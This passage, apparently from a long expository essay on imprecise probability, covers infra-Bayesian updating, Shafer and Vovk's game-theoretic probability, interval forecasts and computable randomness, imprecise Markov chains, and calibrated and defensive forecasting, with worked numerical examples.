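| Sealed coin | Measure left on heads | Measure left on tails | Offset | Value of betting | Value of taking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails (p = 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Heads (p = 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

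The worst case is 2.5 for betting and 1 for taking the payment, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the sealed coin shows tails, the bet loses after "match", but the offset includes what it would have won after "no match". With only one pair, the offset would add the same amount to every option. This would not change the choice, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The scale factor also preserves how well each distribution predicted the evidence, which the generalised Bayes rule discards. Suppose one distribution gave an observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, and the agent would have received 1 if it had observed anything else. The agent now chooses between two actions. The first yields 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, and the second action does the reverse. Conditioning each distribution separately makes the worst case 0 for both actions.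 With the pairs, the first action is worth at least 0.99 and the second may be worth only 0.5, so the agent acts on the distribution that predicted the evidence better. This requires the offset, because scaling alone would shrink the payoffs under the poor predictor and so make it more likely to be the worst case.

This also lets an agent learn which of several sets to believe. An infra-Bayesian agent can give hypotheses such as H and K ordinary prior weights. The update multiplies each weight by a measure of how much is at stake under that hypothesis, given the observation. If the payoff is zero in every history that the data have ruled out, this measure is the lower probability of the data. Each even-numbered flip then multiplies both weights by 1/3, which leaves the odds unchanged, while each head on an odd-numbered flip multiplies the odds for H by 3. After 20 flips the odds for H are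 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The agent is nearly certain about the odd-numbered flips, but its range for the even-numbered ones is still 1/3 to 2/3.

The drawback of consistency is that the agent's choices depend on payoffs in histories that did not happen. Suppose the bet is available only after "match", and after "no match" the agent receives 2. The offset is 1 for both positions of the sealed coin. Betting has a worst case of 1 and taking the payment has a value of 2, so the agent takes the payment. Its evidence, initial credal set and available options are the same as before, and the only difference is in the branch that the referee has ruled out.

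One can reasonably object that, once the agent hears "match", what it would have won after "no match" should no longer matter, because an agent that bets now may be certain to lose. The guarantee of 2.5 applies to the plan as a whole, not to the bet after either announcement. The case for keeping to the plan is strongest when such situations recur. Over many rounds with a new fair flip each time, the agent that always bets averages 2.5 per round, however someone arranges the sealed coins without seeing the flips, while the agent that conditions and plays safe averages 2.

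The computation is manageable in small problems. Restriction and the offset are both linear, so they never create new corners in the set, and Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the corners. But someone still has to specify payoffs for complete histories and work out what the plan would have earned in the branches that the evidence excludes. An agent cannot calculate the offset if it has not decided what it would do after "no match".

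## How does game-theoretic probability work without assuming a distribution?

Game-theoretic probability needs only a price for a bet on the next outcome. One player sets the price, another decides how much to bet at that price, and a third decides the outcome. The theory's theorems hold for every sequence of outcomes, whether or not its frequencies settle. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out the theory in a 2001 book, building on Jean Ville's work from the 1930s.

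### The forecasting game

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next flip is heads and nothing if it is tails. Sceptic starts with a capital of 1, and each round goes like this:

1. Forecaster announces a price p for the ticket.
2. Sceptic chooses a number s of tickets to buy at that price. A negative s means selling.
3. Reality chooses the outcome x, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
4. Sceptic's capital changes by s(x − p).

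Sceptic must bet so that the capital stays at zero or above whichever outcome Reality chooses. With a capital of 1 and a price of 1/2, Sceptic can buy or sell at most two tickets. Buying 0.2 tickets would leave Sceptic with 1.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. The capital of a Sceptic who follows these rules is called a *test supermartingale*.

Prices are good if Sceptic cannot grow rich by betting at them. If Sceptic turns 1 into 1,000, that discredits the prices in the same way that the occurrence of an event singled out in advance would discredit a distribution that gave it probability 1/1,000. This is a betting version of Cournot's principle, in which Sceptic must bet before seeing the outcome, just as the event must be chosen in advance. The theory does not set how much Sceptic must win to discredit the prices. Shafer and Vovk report in their history of the subject that Émile Borel considered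 a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. By the first standard, Sceptic would have to multiply the initial capital by a million.

Forecaster has to specify far less than a full distribution. A distribution over 20 flips gives a probability of heads after each of the 1,048,575 possible histories. Forecaster announces only 20 prices, and can base them on earlier flips or the weather, or choose them arbitrarily. Reality doesn't have to follow a probability law either, and can look at Sceptic's bet before choosing the outcome.

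The test uses only those 20 prices and the 20 outcomes. De Cooman and Hermans (2008) point out in *Imprecise Probability Trees* that a score based on such bets satisfies statistician Philip Dawid's Prequential Principle, under which the assessment of a forecaster should not depend on forecasts for situations that never arose. The infra-Bayesian update, by contrast, depends on payoffs in histories that did not happen.

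### Ville's objection to von Mises

Von Mises's randomness axiom lets a gambler choose which flips to bet on. In 1939 Ville objected that a gambler can also vary the stakes, and that this can make someone rich who would otherwise only break even. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and De Cooman, 2022) describes the kind of sequence where this can happen. The frequency of heads converges to 1/2 in every subsequence that a computable selection rule picks out, but in the whole sequence it approaches 1/2 only from below. Flips of a fair coin would not do this, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the lead would keep switching between heads and tails forever.

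Suppose heads never outnumber tails in a sequence of this kind. Sceptic can beat it by starting with 1, staking 1 on tails at even odds on every flip, and stopping if the money runs out. Sceptic's capital is always 1 plus the lead of tails over heads, so it never falls below 1.

The lead of tails over heads also grows without limit, and Sceptic's capital rises with it. Otherwise, the lead would keep returning to some level, say 3, and after a certain point never go below it. Every later flip made at a lead of 3 would then have to be tails, so the rule "select the flips before which tails lead by exactly 3" would pick out a subsequence that is eventually all tails, which the randomness axiom forbids.

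Ville concluded that betting strategies should replace selection rules as the test of randomness. The main modern definitions of a random sequence can all be stated in terms of such strategies.

### Probability as a starting capital

The game also defines probabilities for events that span many rounds. The *game-theoretic upper probability* of an event is the smallest starting capital with which Sceptic, without ever risking debt, can guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens. (If there is no smallest one, the upper probability is the greatest lower bound of such capitals.) The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen.

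For example, if the price is always 1/2, the upper probability of two heads in a row is 1/4. Sceptic starts with 1/4 and stakes it all on heads. If the first toss is heads, Sceptic has 1/2, stakes it all on heads again, and has 1 if the second toss is also heads. The upper probability of not getting two heads is 3/4, so the lower probability of two heads is 1 − 3/4, which is also 1/4.

The upper and lower prices can differ when Forecaster does not price everything. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome y can be any number from −1 to 1 and has a price of 0. A Sceptic who starts with 1/4 and buys 3/4 of a unit of y ends up with 1/4 + 3y/4, which is at least y³ for every possible y. No smaller starting capital is enough, so the upper price of y³ is 1/4. By symmetry, its lower price is −1/4, and the price of y leaves the price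 of y³ open within that range.

*Ville's inequality* connects capital and probability. For any test supermartingale and any number c > 1, the upper probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The proof uses a second strategy that starts with 1/c instead of 1, copies every bet at 1/c of its size, and stops when its capital reaches 1. It reaches 1 whenever the original strategy would have reached c.

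If outcomes do come from a distribution that agrees with the prices, meaning that no available bet ever has a positive expected gain, the same bound applies to ordinary probability. The bound holds even if Sceptic checks the capital after every flip and stops at the best moment.

### The law of large numbers as a betting strategy

De Cooman and Hermans prove a law of large numbers by giving Sceptic a strategy, adapted from one of Shafer and Vovk's. Let gᵢ be Forecaster's gain in round i from a bet of standard size, such as x − p for buying one ticket, and suppose that gains and losses are never larger than B. Sceptic takes the other side of the bet and stakes a fixed share of the current capital, so that after n rounds the capital is

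Kₙ = (1 − δg₁)(1 − δg₂)⋯(1 − δgₙ),

where δ is a small positive number. The argument has four steps:

1. If δ is below 1/(2B), every factor is greater than 1/2, so Sceptic never risks debt.
2. For x > −1/2, ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x². Therefore ln Kₙ ≥ −δΣgᵢ − δ²Σgᵢ².
3. Suppose Forecaster's average gain is below −e, for some e smaller than B. Then −Σgᵢ is greater than ne, and Σgᵢ² is at most nB², so ln Kₙ ≥ nδ(e − δB²).
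4. The right-hand side is largest when δ = e/(2B²), which gives Kₙ ≥ exp(e²n/(4B²)).

With e = 0.1, B = 1 and n = 10,000, Sceptic uses δ = 0.05 and ends with capital of at least exp(25), or about 72 billion. The upper probability that Forecaster loses more than 0.1 per round on average over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. After 1,000 rounds, Sceptic's guaranteed capital would have been only about 12.

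The proof does not require the rounds to be independent or alike. The theorem concerns the gap between the average outcome and the average price, and it does not imply that any frequency converges. Chebyshev's theorem also lets the two averages move together, but it needs a distribution with independent trials. In the game-theoretic theorem, either the gap is small or Sceptic becomes rich.

This strategy requires Sceptic to choose e in advance. Sceptic can avoid this by dividing the initial capital among many accounts, with half in an account that uses δ = 1/(4B), a quarter in one that uses 1/(8B), and so on. If Forecaster's average gain falls below −e infinitely often for some e > 0, however small, every account with δ below e/B² grows without limit. With a second set of accounts betting in the opposite direction, Sceptic's capital is unbounded on every sequence where the average gap between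 outcomes and prices does not converge to zero. This result is a strong law of large numbers that applies to each sequence individually.

### Forecasts that are intervals

Forecaster may be unwilling to buy and sell tickets at the same price. In the version of the game in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise* (De Cooman and De Bock, 2021), Forecaster announces an interval of prices. Forecaster will buy a ticket at the lower end and sell one at the upper end, so Sceptic can sell only at the lower price and buy only at the upper price. Equivalently, Sceptic may choose any bet whose expected gain is zero or negative for every probability in the interval.

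A wider interval gives Sceptic fewer useful bets. Against the interval from 0 to 1, Sceptic would have to buy tickets for 1 or sell them for nothing, and could never make a profit. This forecast passes every test because it rules out no probability. Sceptic's failure to grow rich is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts are good, since the intervals may be too wide or a different strategy might have succeeded.

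Suppose Forecaster announces the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 for heads before each of two flips. The upper probability of two heads is 4/9, because Sceptic can start with 4/9, bet everything on heads at a price of 2/3 each time, and have 2/3 after the first head and 1 after the second. The lower probability is 1/9. Walley and Fine got the same numbers by multiplying the bounds for independent flips.

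The game does not assume that the two flips are independent, which affects the probability that they differ. A Sceptic with 2/3 can skip the first flip, then spend the 2/3 on a bet that pays 1 if the second flip lands on the other side. The upper probability is therefore 2/3 and, by a similar argument, the lower probability is 1/3. If the flips were independent, and each coin's probability of heads were between 1/3 and 2/3, the probability that they differ would lie between 4/9 and 5/9. The wider range is right for the game because Reality can choose the second coin after seeing the first result.

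### The bridge to Walley's theory

De Cooman and Hermans prove that Forecaster's prices correspond exactly to the buying and selling prices in Walley's theory. An agent in Walley's theory has a set of gambles it accepts, while Sceptic has a set of available bets in the game. If each available bet is the other side of a gamble that Forecaster accepts, Sceptic's gain is always Forecaster's loss. The main consistency conditions also correspond, since Forecaster avoids a sure loss exactly when Sceptic has no bet that wins whatever Reality does.

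Their *Matching Theorem* states that every such game has a matching Walley-style model of beliefs, and vice versa. The game and the model give the same lower and upper prices for all gambles, including those that depend on many rounds. Shafer and Vovk's upper price for a gamble is the smallest starting capital that lets Sceptic match its payoff, and Walley's natural extension gives the same number.

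The theorem covers games with a limit on the number of rounds. For endless games, De Cooman and Hermans note that Shafer and Vovk implicitly use stronger consistency axioms, so their lower prices can be higher than Walley's. Matching also requires something that testing does not: to price gambles that span several rounds, Forecaster must commit at the start to prices for every situation that might arise.

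Each theory gains something from the other. Game-theoretic probability gives Walley's theory a quick method of calculation, which works backwards from the last round and uses only one round's prices at a time. For example, if the interval for heads is 1/3 to 2/3 on every flip, the lower probability of 20 heads in a row takes 20 multiplications and comes to (1/3)²⁰. Checking every combination of interval endpoints across the 20 flips would mean more than a million cases. In models where the next state depends only on the current one, the work of calculating backwards grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

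Shafer and Vovk's theory can now be interpreted in terms of belief. Under this interpretation, the law of large numbers means that a coherent Forecaster must expect not to lose money on average. Applied to both ends of an interval forecast, the law implies that the frequency of heads should lie between the average lower and upper prices. Over 10,000 flips, the upper probability that the frequency is more than 0.1 outside this range is at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

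Dawid showed that a Bayesian who makes precise forecasts must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. De Cooman and De Bock extend this line of work to interval forecasts, with results about limiting frequencies in infinite sequences. An imprecise Bayesian is therefore also well calibrated according to its own beliefs.

That is a statement about Forecaster's confidence, and confidence can be misplaced. A Forecaster who announces 1/2 before every flip of the two-coin sequence is just as certain of being calibrated, and the frequency still falls to 4/9 in every cycle. (Some methods do guarantee calibration on every sequence. One of them, defensive forecasting, chooses each forecast so that a given strategy for Sceptic cannot win.)

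### Betting on the two-coin sequence

A Sceptic who knows the rule for the two-coin sequence can easily beat a constant forecast of 1/2. While the 1/3 coin is in use, Sceptic stakes a third of the capital on tails at even odds. This multiplies the capital by 4/3 with probability 2/3 and by 2/3 with probability 1/3, so its logarithm grows on average by

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats per flip.

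While the 2/3 coin is in use, the same stake on heads does equally well. The capital typically doubles about every 12 flips. Choosing stakes to maximise this growth rate is called Kelly betting.

| Forecast before every flip | Best average growth for a Sceptic who knows the rule |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.057 nats per flip |
| 4/9 to 1/2 | 0.041 nats per flip |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | none |
| The chance for the coin in use | none |

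The overall range, from 4/9 to 1/2, does little to protect Forecaster from an opponent who knows when to buy and when to sell. If Forecaster instead quotes the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, no available bet has a positive expected gain. By Ville's inequality, even a Sceptic who knows the rule then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the capital by 1,000.

The growth rate of 0.057 nats is also the rate at which a forecaster who always says 1/2 falls behind an informed one in log loss. The two are equal because Sceptic can turn any rival forecast into a bet. If a rival gives heads probability q and the price is p, Sceptic can place a bet that multiplies the capital by q/p after heads and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after tails. The capital is then always the probability the rival gave to the whole record divided by the probability Forecaster gave it.

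So Sceptic does not have to know the rule. It could take its rival forecasts from the Bayesian switching agent, which knows the two coins but assumes that they swap at random with probability one in a million. Betting on those forecasts would gain Sceptic about 58,900 nats over the first 2²⁰ flips, compared with about 59,400 from knowing the rule.

Sceptic can reject the constant forecast even without suspecting that there are two coins. In a strategy Frongillo mentions, Sceptic bets on whichever side has come up more often so far, staking a share of capital equal to that side's lead divided by the number of the current flip. This amounts to using the forecasts of an exchangeable Bayesian agent as the rival. By flip 1,572,864, when the frequency has fallen to 4/9, the capital is about e⁹⁷⁰⁰. By flip 2,097,152, the frequency is back at 1/2 and the capital is down to roughly a thousandth of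 its initial value. The cycle repeats on a larger scale. A Sceptic who stops at a target set in advance keeps the winnings and has refuted the forecast, even though the strategy uses a false model of the data.

### When do the two kinds of probability agree?

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how to divide the prize in an interrupted contest. Frongillo traces the difference between the two kinds of probability to their answers. Suppose the prize is 100, two equally good players are playing the best of three matches, and one of them, Alexa, has lost the first. Pascal's method works backwards. If Alexa wins the next match, the players are level and her share is 50, and if she loses, she gets nothing. Her share now is therefore 25. Fermat's method lists the four equally likely results of the two remaining matches. Alexa takes the prize in only one of them, so her share is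 again 25.

Pascal's answer is also a betting strategy. Someone with 25 who stakes it all on Alexa at even odds, and then stakes the resulting 50, ends up with exactly what Alexa wins. Fermat's answer is a calculation from a distribution. Frongillo treats the two as opposing sides of one zero-sum game:

- If Reality has to announce a distribution first, it does best to choose one that agrees with the prices, since Sceptic could exploit any other. The value of the game is then the highest probability of the event under any such distribution.
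- If Sceptic has to announce a strategy first, the value is the game-theoretic upper probability.

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the value when Sceptic moves first is at least as high as when Reality does. *Minimax duality* holds when the two values are equal.

The inequality alone turns game-theoretic results into ordinary ones. For example, Sceptic's strategy for the strong law proves that the law fails with probability zero under every distribution that agrees with the prices. Turning ordinary results into game-theoretic ones requires duality. Frongillo, in a self-described work in progress, proves duality under certain conditions for any finite number of rounds, even when each round has infinitely many possible outcomes. Where duality holds, a suitable theorem about distributions implies that Sceptic has a matching strategy.

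Frongillo leaves the general case of infinitely many rounds as a conjecture. Shafer and Vovk had already proved duality for infinitely many rounds when each round has finitely many outcomes, as with coin flips, under a continuity condition. Frongillo also shows that if we give up countable additivity, duality holds whenever the available bets form a convex set. Some philosophers have proposed dropping the same axiom so that a Bayesian agent could doubt its own convergence.

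For duality to hold in changing environments, the distributions that agree with the prices must include those in which Reality switches from one law to another partway through, depending on what has happened so far. In the example of two flips priced from 1/3 to 2/3, independent flips differ with probability at most 5/9, but Sceptic needs a capital of 2/3. The probability reaches 2/3 only if Reality can use the 1/3 coin after heads and the 2/3 coin after tails. A result that depends on independence therefore has no direct counterpart in the game, but one that allows each chance to depend on the past often does.

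Even when the game-theoretic and measure-theoretic probabilities are equal, Sceptic's strategy contains information that the probability does not. For a fair coin, the probability is zero that the frequency of heads fails to converge to 1/2, and also zero that it approaches 1/2 only from below. Sceptic exploits these two events with different bets. A proof by duality shows that Sceptic has a strategy but does not identify it.

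## Is an interval only a simplified picture of a changing probability?

On the two-coin sequence, no Sceptic can expect to profit from a Forecaster who quotes the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 before every flip, or from one who quotes the exact chance for the coin in use. This suggests an objection to intervals in general. Perhaps every outcome has an exact probability, which changes over time, and the interval only reflects the agent's failure to track it.

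The objection is correct for the two-coin sequence. In general, the answer depends on whether a program has to produce the exact forecasts. If it does, some sequences fit an interval but no exact forecast. Without that requirement, there is always an exact forecast that fits, but no agent may be able to find it.

### Sequences that no program can beat

A *forecasting system* gives a forecast, either a number or an interval, for the next flip after every possible history. A sequence is *random* for the system if no computable test supermartingale grows without limit on it, which means that no program that calculates Sceptic's bets from the earlier outcomes can make Sceptic arbitrarily rich.

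This is *computable randomness*. Martin-Löf randomness is stricter, because it also allows strategies whose capital a program can only approximate from below. Schnorr randomness is more lenient, because Sceptic's capital has to grow at a computable rate to count against the forecasts. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) shows that the Martin-Löf and Schnorr versions for intervals can also be defined with statistical tests. The betting and test definitions agree at least when the forecasts are computable and not degenerate (a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 is degenerate).

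Widening an interval takes bets away from Sceptic, so a sequence that is random for one interval is random for every wider one. Every sequence is random for the interval from 0 to 1, which leaves Sceptic no useful bets. A sequence made of runs of n/8 tails and then n/8 heads is random for no narrower interval, because a program can predict every flip.

The two-coin sequence has a computable exact forecast, since a program can read the second binary digit of the flip's number and quote 1/3 or 2/3. With probability one, the flips are random for this forecast. A constant forecast, by contrast, fits only if it is an interval that contains both 1/3 and 2/3. De Cooman and De Bock prove this for two coins that alternate at every flip, and the same argument works here:

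1. If the interval contains both numbers, it contains the true chance at every flip. Every bet it offers Sceptic is then also available at the exact price, where no computable strategy succeeds.
2. If the lower end is above 1/3, say 0.4, Sceptic can wait for flips whose second digit is 0 and sell heads tickets for 0.4. Only a third of these tickets pay, so with small enough stakes Sceptic's capital grows without limit.
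3. If the upper end is below 2/3, Sceptic can buy heads tickets when the second digit is 1.

De Cooman and De Bock (2017), in *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise*, describe this as trading precision for a simpler model. The interval is simpler because it leaves out the schedule, but it is less precise because it also fits a fair coin, or the 1/3 coin used forever. An agent that knows the schedule has no reason to make this trade.

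### What the interval implies about frequencies

Suppose a sequence is random for the constant interval [a, b], and a computable selection rule picks out infinitely many of its flips. If fₘ is the frequency of heads among the first m selected flips, De Cooman and De Bock prove that

a ≤ lim inf fₘ ≤ lim sup fₘ ≤ b.

The frequency must eventually stay within any small distance of the interval, but it can keep moving inside the interval. When a = b, the theorem reduces to a known result about exact forecasts, in which the frequency must converge.

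The proof reuses the betting strategy from the law of large numbers, but Sceptic bets only on the selected flips. If the frequency of heads among them fell below a by some fixed amount infinitely often, Sceptic's capital would grow without limit and the sequence would not be random for the interval. (For Schnorr randomness, the theorem covers only rules that depend on the flip's number and not on earlier outcomes.)

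The converse is false, as Ville's objection to von Mises showed for exact forecasts. In another of De Cooman and De Bock's examples, the chance of heads is alternately above and below 1/2, and after n flips it differs from 1/2 by √(8/(n + 33)). By flip 1,000,000 this gap is less than 0.003, and the frequency of heads converges to 1/2 along every computable selection rule. But the gap shrinks so slowly that, if the price is always 1/2, a Sceptic who knows the pattern can typically multiply the capital by about e¹⁶⁹ over those million flips. The sequence is random for every interval with 1/2 strictly inside it but not for 1/2 itself, so no interval is the narrowest one that fits.

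### Imprecision that no program can remove

In these examples, anyone who knows the pattern can give an exact forecast that changes with it. But De Cooman and De Bock also prove that for every interval of non-zero width, some sequence is random for that interval but not for any computable forecasting system whose widest forecast is narrower than the interval. So no computable exact forecast fits that sequence, even one that changes at every flip.

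The construction is easiest to follow for exact forecasts and the interval from 1/3 to 2/3:

1. List all the computable forecasters as F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on.
2. Assign the odd-numbered flips to F₀, the flips whose number is divisible by 2 but not 4 to F₁, those divisible by 4 but not 8 to F₂, and so on. Each forecaster gets infinitely many flips.
3. Before each flip, calculate its forecaster's probability of heads to two decimal places. If the result is at most 0.50, use the 2/3 coin. Otherwise, use the 1/3 coin.

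Each forecaster is then wrong by at least 0.16 on all of its own flips. A Sceptic who bets against it on those flips gains at least 0.05 nats per flip on average, and so becomes arbitrarily rich. Someone who always quotes the interval is safe, because the true chance never leaves it. Forecasters who announce narrower intervals fail just as exact ones do, because their intervals cannot cover both ends of the full interval.

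A defender of exact probabilities has two good replies. First, the construction uses an exact chance at every flip. Second, no program could carry it out, because no program can decide which other programs would produce a forecast after every history. If a program chose between the two coins, even using hidden coin flips of its own, the conditional probability of heads given the outcomes so far would be a computable exact forecast. The theorem therefore applies only to environments that no program with access to random coins could simulate.

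However, the second reply does not apply to a smaller version of the construction. Suppose the list contains only forecasters that take at most n² steps before flip n. An environment with more computing time can run them all, so it can be an ordinary program with two coins and still defeat every exact forecaster on the list. An exact forecast that fits the sequence exists and is computable, but an agent restricted to n² steps cannot produce it in time. This case seems more important for a real agent, because its computing time is limited and its environment may contain systems with more.

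### The exact forecast that always exists

Persiau and colleagues then dropped the requirement that forecasts be computable. They prove that for every interval [p, q] of non-zero width, some changing exact forecast has the same random sequences. De Cooman and De Bock's theorem implies that this forecast cannot be computable.

For the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, it can be built from an endless record of fair-coin flips. Forecaster quotes 1/3 for each flip where the record has tails and 2/3 where it has heads. With probability one, the record has the properties that the proof needs:

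1. Take any computable strategy that is allowed against these changing prices. Mark every flip at which, after some history, it would make a bet with a positive expected gain at a price of 1/3.
2. The strategy could not make such a bet if the price were 1/3, so the price at every marked flip must be 2/3.
3. If there were infinitely many marked flips, the marks would be a selection rule that picked out only heads from the record. There are only countably many computable strategies, so with probability one the record defeats all the rules that arise in this way. The number of marked flips is therefore finite.
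4. The same argument applies to bets with a positive expected gain at a price of 2/3. From some flip onwards, every bet the strategy makes is therefore one that the interval would also have allowed.

So if no computable strategy gets rich against the interval, none gets rich against the changing exact forecast. A sequence is therefore random for a constant interval exactly when it is random for at least one exact forecasting system inside that interval. This seems to support the objection, since the theory of random sequences could apparently do without constant intervals.

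But the equivalence depends on Sceptic's program receiving only the outcomes, not the forecasts. That makes no difference when the forecasts are computable, because the program can calculate them. When they are not, Sceptic has to bet without knowing the forecast, and after a while can make only bets that are acceptable at both 1/3 and 2/3. Flips of the 1/3 coin alone are random for the interval, so they are also random for an exact forecast that is 2/3 about half the time. A Sceptic who could see the forecasts would become rich by betting on tails whenever the forecast was 2/3.

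For the interval from 0 to 1, the matching exact forecast is 0 or 1 before every flip. Every sequence is random for that forecast, even the one in which it is wrong on every flip.

Persiau and colleagues leave open whether non-computable forecasts are philosophically acceptable, but argue that they are useless for learning. The agent would have to discover the record of coin flips behind the forecast, and that record has no finite description. They also mention a simpler exact forecast that fits any sequence by giving probability 1 to whatever happens next. To learn it, the agent would need to know the whole sequence in advance. They consider a constant interval much more feasible to learn, but leave the statistical methods to future work.

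The best remaining defence of exact probabilities is to treat them as facts about the world that may be impossible to compute or learn. Neither theorem refutes this view. If it is right, an interval is a simplified picture, but the agent may have no usable alternative. The agent can only issue forecasts that it has the computing power to produce, and on some sequences a bettor would beat every such exact forecast but not a constant interval.

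### Bounds for every changing chain

A fixed range can also make calculations easier when the probabilities keep changing. In an *imprecise Markov chain*, the next state depends only on the current one, and a set of transition probabilities replaces the exact ones. The set can stay the same at every step. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) uses a common interpretation in which the set represents every exact chain whose transition probabilities stay within it, including those whose probabilities change from step to step.

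Suppose a server is either busy or idle each minute. If it is busy, the probability that it will be busy the next minute is between 0.1 and 0.4. If it is idle, that probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. These probabilities can change every minute within their ranges. If the server is busy now, how likely is it to be busy in three minutes?

The calculation works backwards from the end:

| Minutes left | Lowest probability, if busy now | Lowest, if idle now | Highest, if busy now | Highest, if idle now |
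|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.825 |

Each row uses only the row above it. For example, suppose the server is busy with two minutes left, and let p be the probability that it is busy in the next minute. The lowest probability that it is busy at the end is the minimum of 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p), which is 0.40, at p = 0.4. With one minute left, the minimum is at the other end of the range, p = 0.1.

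The answer is therefore between 0.175 and 0.70. These bounds are exact, because some chain reaches each of them. To reach 0.175, the transition probabilities must be at the lower ends of their ranges in the first minute, at the upper ends in the second and at the lower ends again in the third. If the probabilities had to stay constant, the answer would lie between 0.244 and 0.550. An analyst who tried every constant chain would underestimate the uncertainty.

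*A Recursive Algorithm for Computing Inferences in Imprecise Markov Chains* (T'Joens, Krak and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this method that also covers the probability of reaching a state and the expected time to reach it. For example, the probability that the busy server is idle at least once in the next three minutes is between 0.936 and 0.999.

Working backwards keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of time points, as it does for prices in the betting game. For the server, a forecast 100 minutes ahead takes 400 small calculations like the one above. Checking every combination of endpoints would involve more than 10⁶⁰ chains.

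By then the starting state hardly matters, and the probability that the server is busy lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Constant chains would give only 0.4 to 0.6. If a single chain alternates each minute between the lower and upper ends of the ranges, the probability eventually alternates between values arbitrarily close to 0.2 and 0.8.

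## Can forecasts stay calibrated whatever the outcomes are?

A forecaster can try to make its forecasts agree with the outcomes without finding the true chance of each outcome. Some methods achieve this on every sequence of outcomes, whether or not its frequencies settle. They work only if the forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random, or if the test of calibration treats almost equal forecasts alike.

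### Measuring the error

Let pₜ be the forecast for flip t, and let xₜ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The usual measure of miscalibration over T flips is the *ℓ1 calibration error*:

Cal = Σₚ |Σ (xₜ − p)|,

where the inner sum covers the flips with forecast p and the outer sum covers every value the forecaster used. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.7 ten times and sees six heads, then announces 0.2 five times and sees two heads. The errors are |6 − 7| and |2 − 1|, so Cal is 2. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if Cal/T goes to zero.

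No constant forecast stays calibrated on the two-coin sequence. If the forecast is always 1/2, the error after 2²⁰ flips is only a few hundred, due to chance. Half a million flips later it is about 87,000, or one eighteenth of all flips, and the same happens in every cycle. Any other constant fails too, because the frequency of heads keeps moving away from it.

### An opponent who can predict the forecast

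Oakes and Dawid each showed in 1985 that every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on some sequence of outcomes. An opponent can produce such a sequence by calculating each forecast in advance, then choosing heads if the forecast probability of heads is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. The environment that no Bayesian agent can include in its prior uses the same method.

Every forecast below 1/2 is then followed by heads and every other forecast by tails, so each forecast misses by at least 1/2. Misses at the same forecast value are all in the same direction and never cancel, so Cal is at least T/2.

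Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found in 1998 that a forecaster can defeat this opponent by randomizing. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.45 or 0.55, each with probability 1/2. The opponent may know these probabilities but must fix the outcome before the draw. Heads then come up about equally often after each forecast, so the opponent can no longer make heads follow the low forecast and tails follow the high one.

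*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes a method of this kind that Foster published in 1999. The forecaster picks each forecast from a grid of values, such as 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, and records how often heads followed each one.

1. If the frequency of heads after some value is within 0.05 of that value, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values such that heads have been too frequent after the lower one and too rare after the higher one. Choose between them at random.

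Such a pair always exists in the second case. Heads cannot be too rare after a forecast of 0.05 or too frequent after one of 0.95, so the direction of the error must change somewhere in between.

A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves fewer flips for each value. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains that with m grid values and T flips, rounding adds an error of about T/m and chance adds about √(mT). The best choice is m ≈ T^(1/3), which makes both terms about T^(2/3). For a million flips, this means about 100 grid values and an error of around 1% of the flips, ignoring constant factors.

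### Defensive forecasting

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, showed how to avoid randomness by changing the test. In the forecasting game, Sceptic bets after seeing the forecast. Forecaster can get ahead of this by working out what Sceptic would bet at each possible forecast. Let S(p) be the number of heads tickets that Sceptic would buy at price p, with a negative number for selling. Sceptic's gain is S(p)(x − p). If S is continuous, Forecaster can prevent any gain:

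1. If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1. Sceptic wants to buy, but a ticket that costs 1 can never make a profit.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0. Sceptic wants to sell tickets for nothing, or not to bet.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. By the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere in between, so forecast that value.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, call this procedure anticorrelation search and find the zero by repeatedly halving the interval.

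For a test of calibration, Sceptic should exploit earlier errors at similar forecasts. A simple choice is

S(p) = Σ (1 − |p − pᵢ|)(xᵢ − pᵢ),

summed over all earlier rounds i. If heads have been too frequent after forecasts near p, Sceptic buys heads tickets. The table shows the first eight rounds against the opponent of Oakes and Dawid. There is no bet in round 1, so Forecaster can start anywhere, and here it starts at 1/2.

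| Round | S(0) | S(1) | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Tails |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 | Heads |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | Tails |
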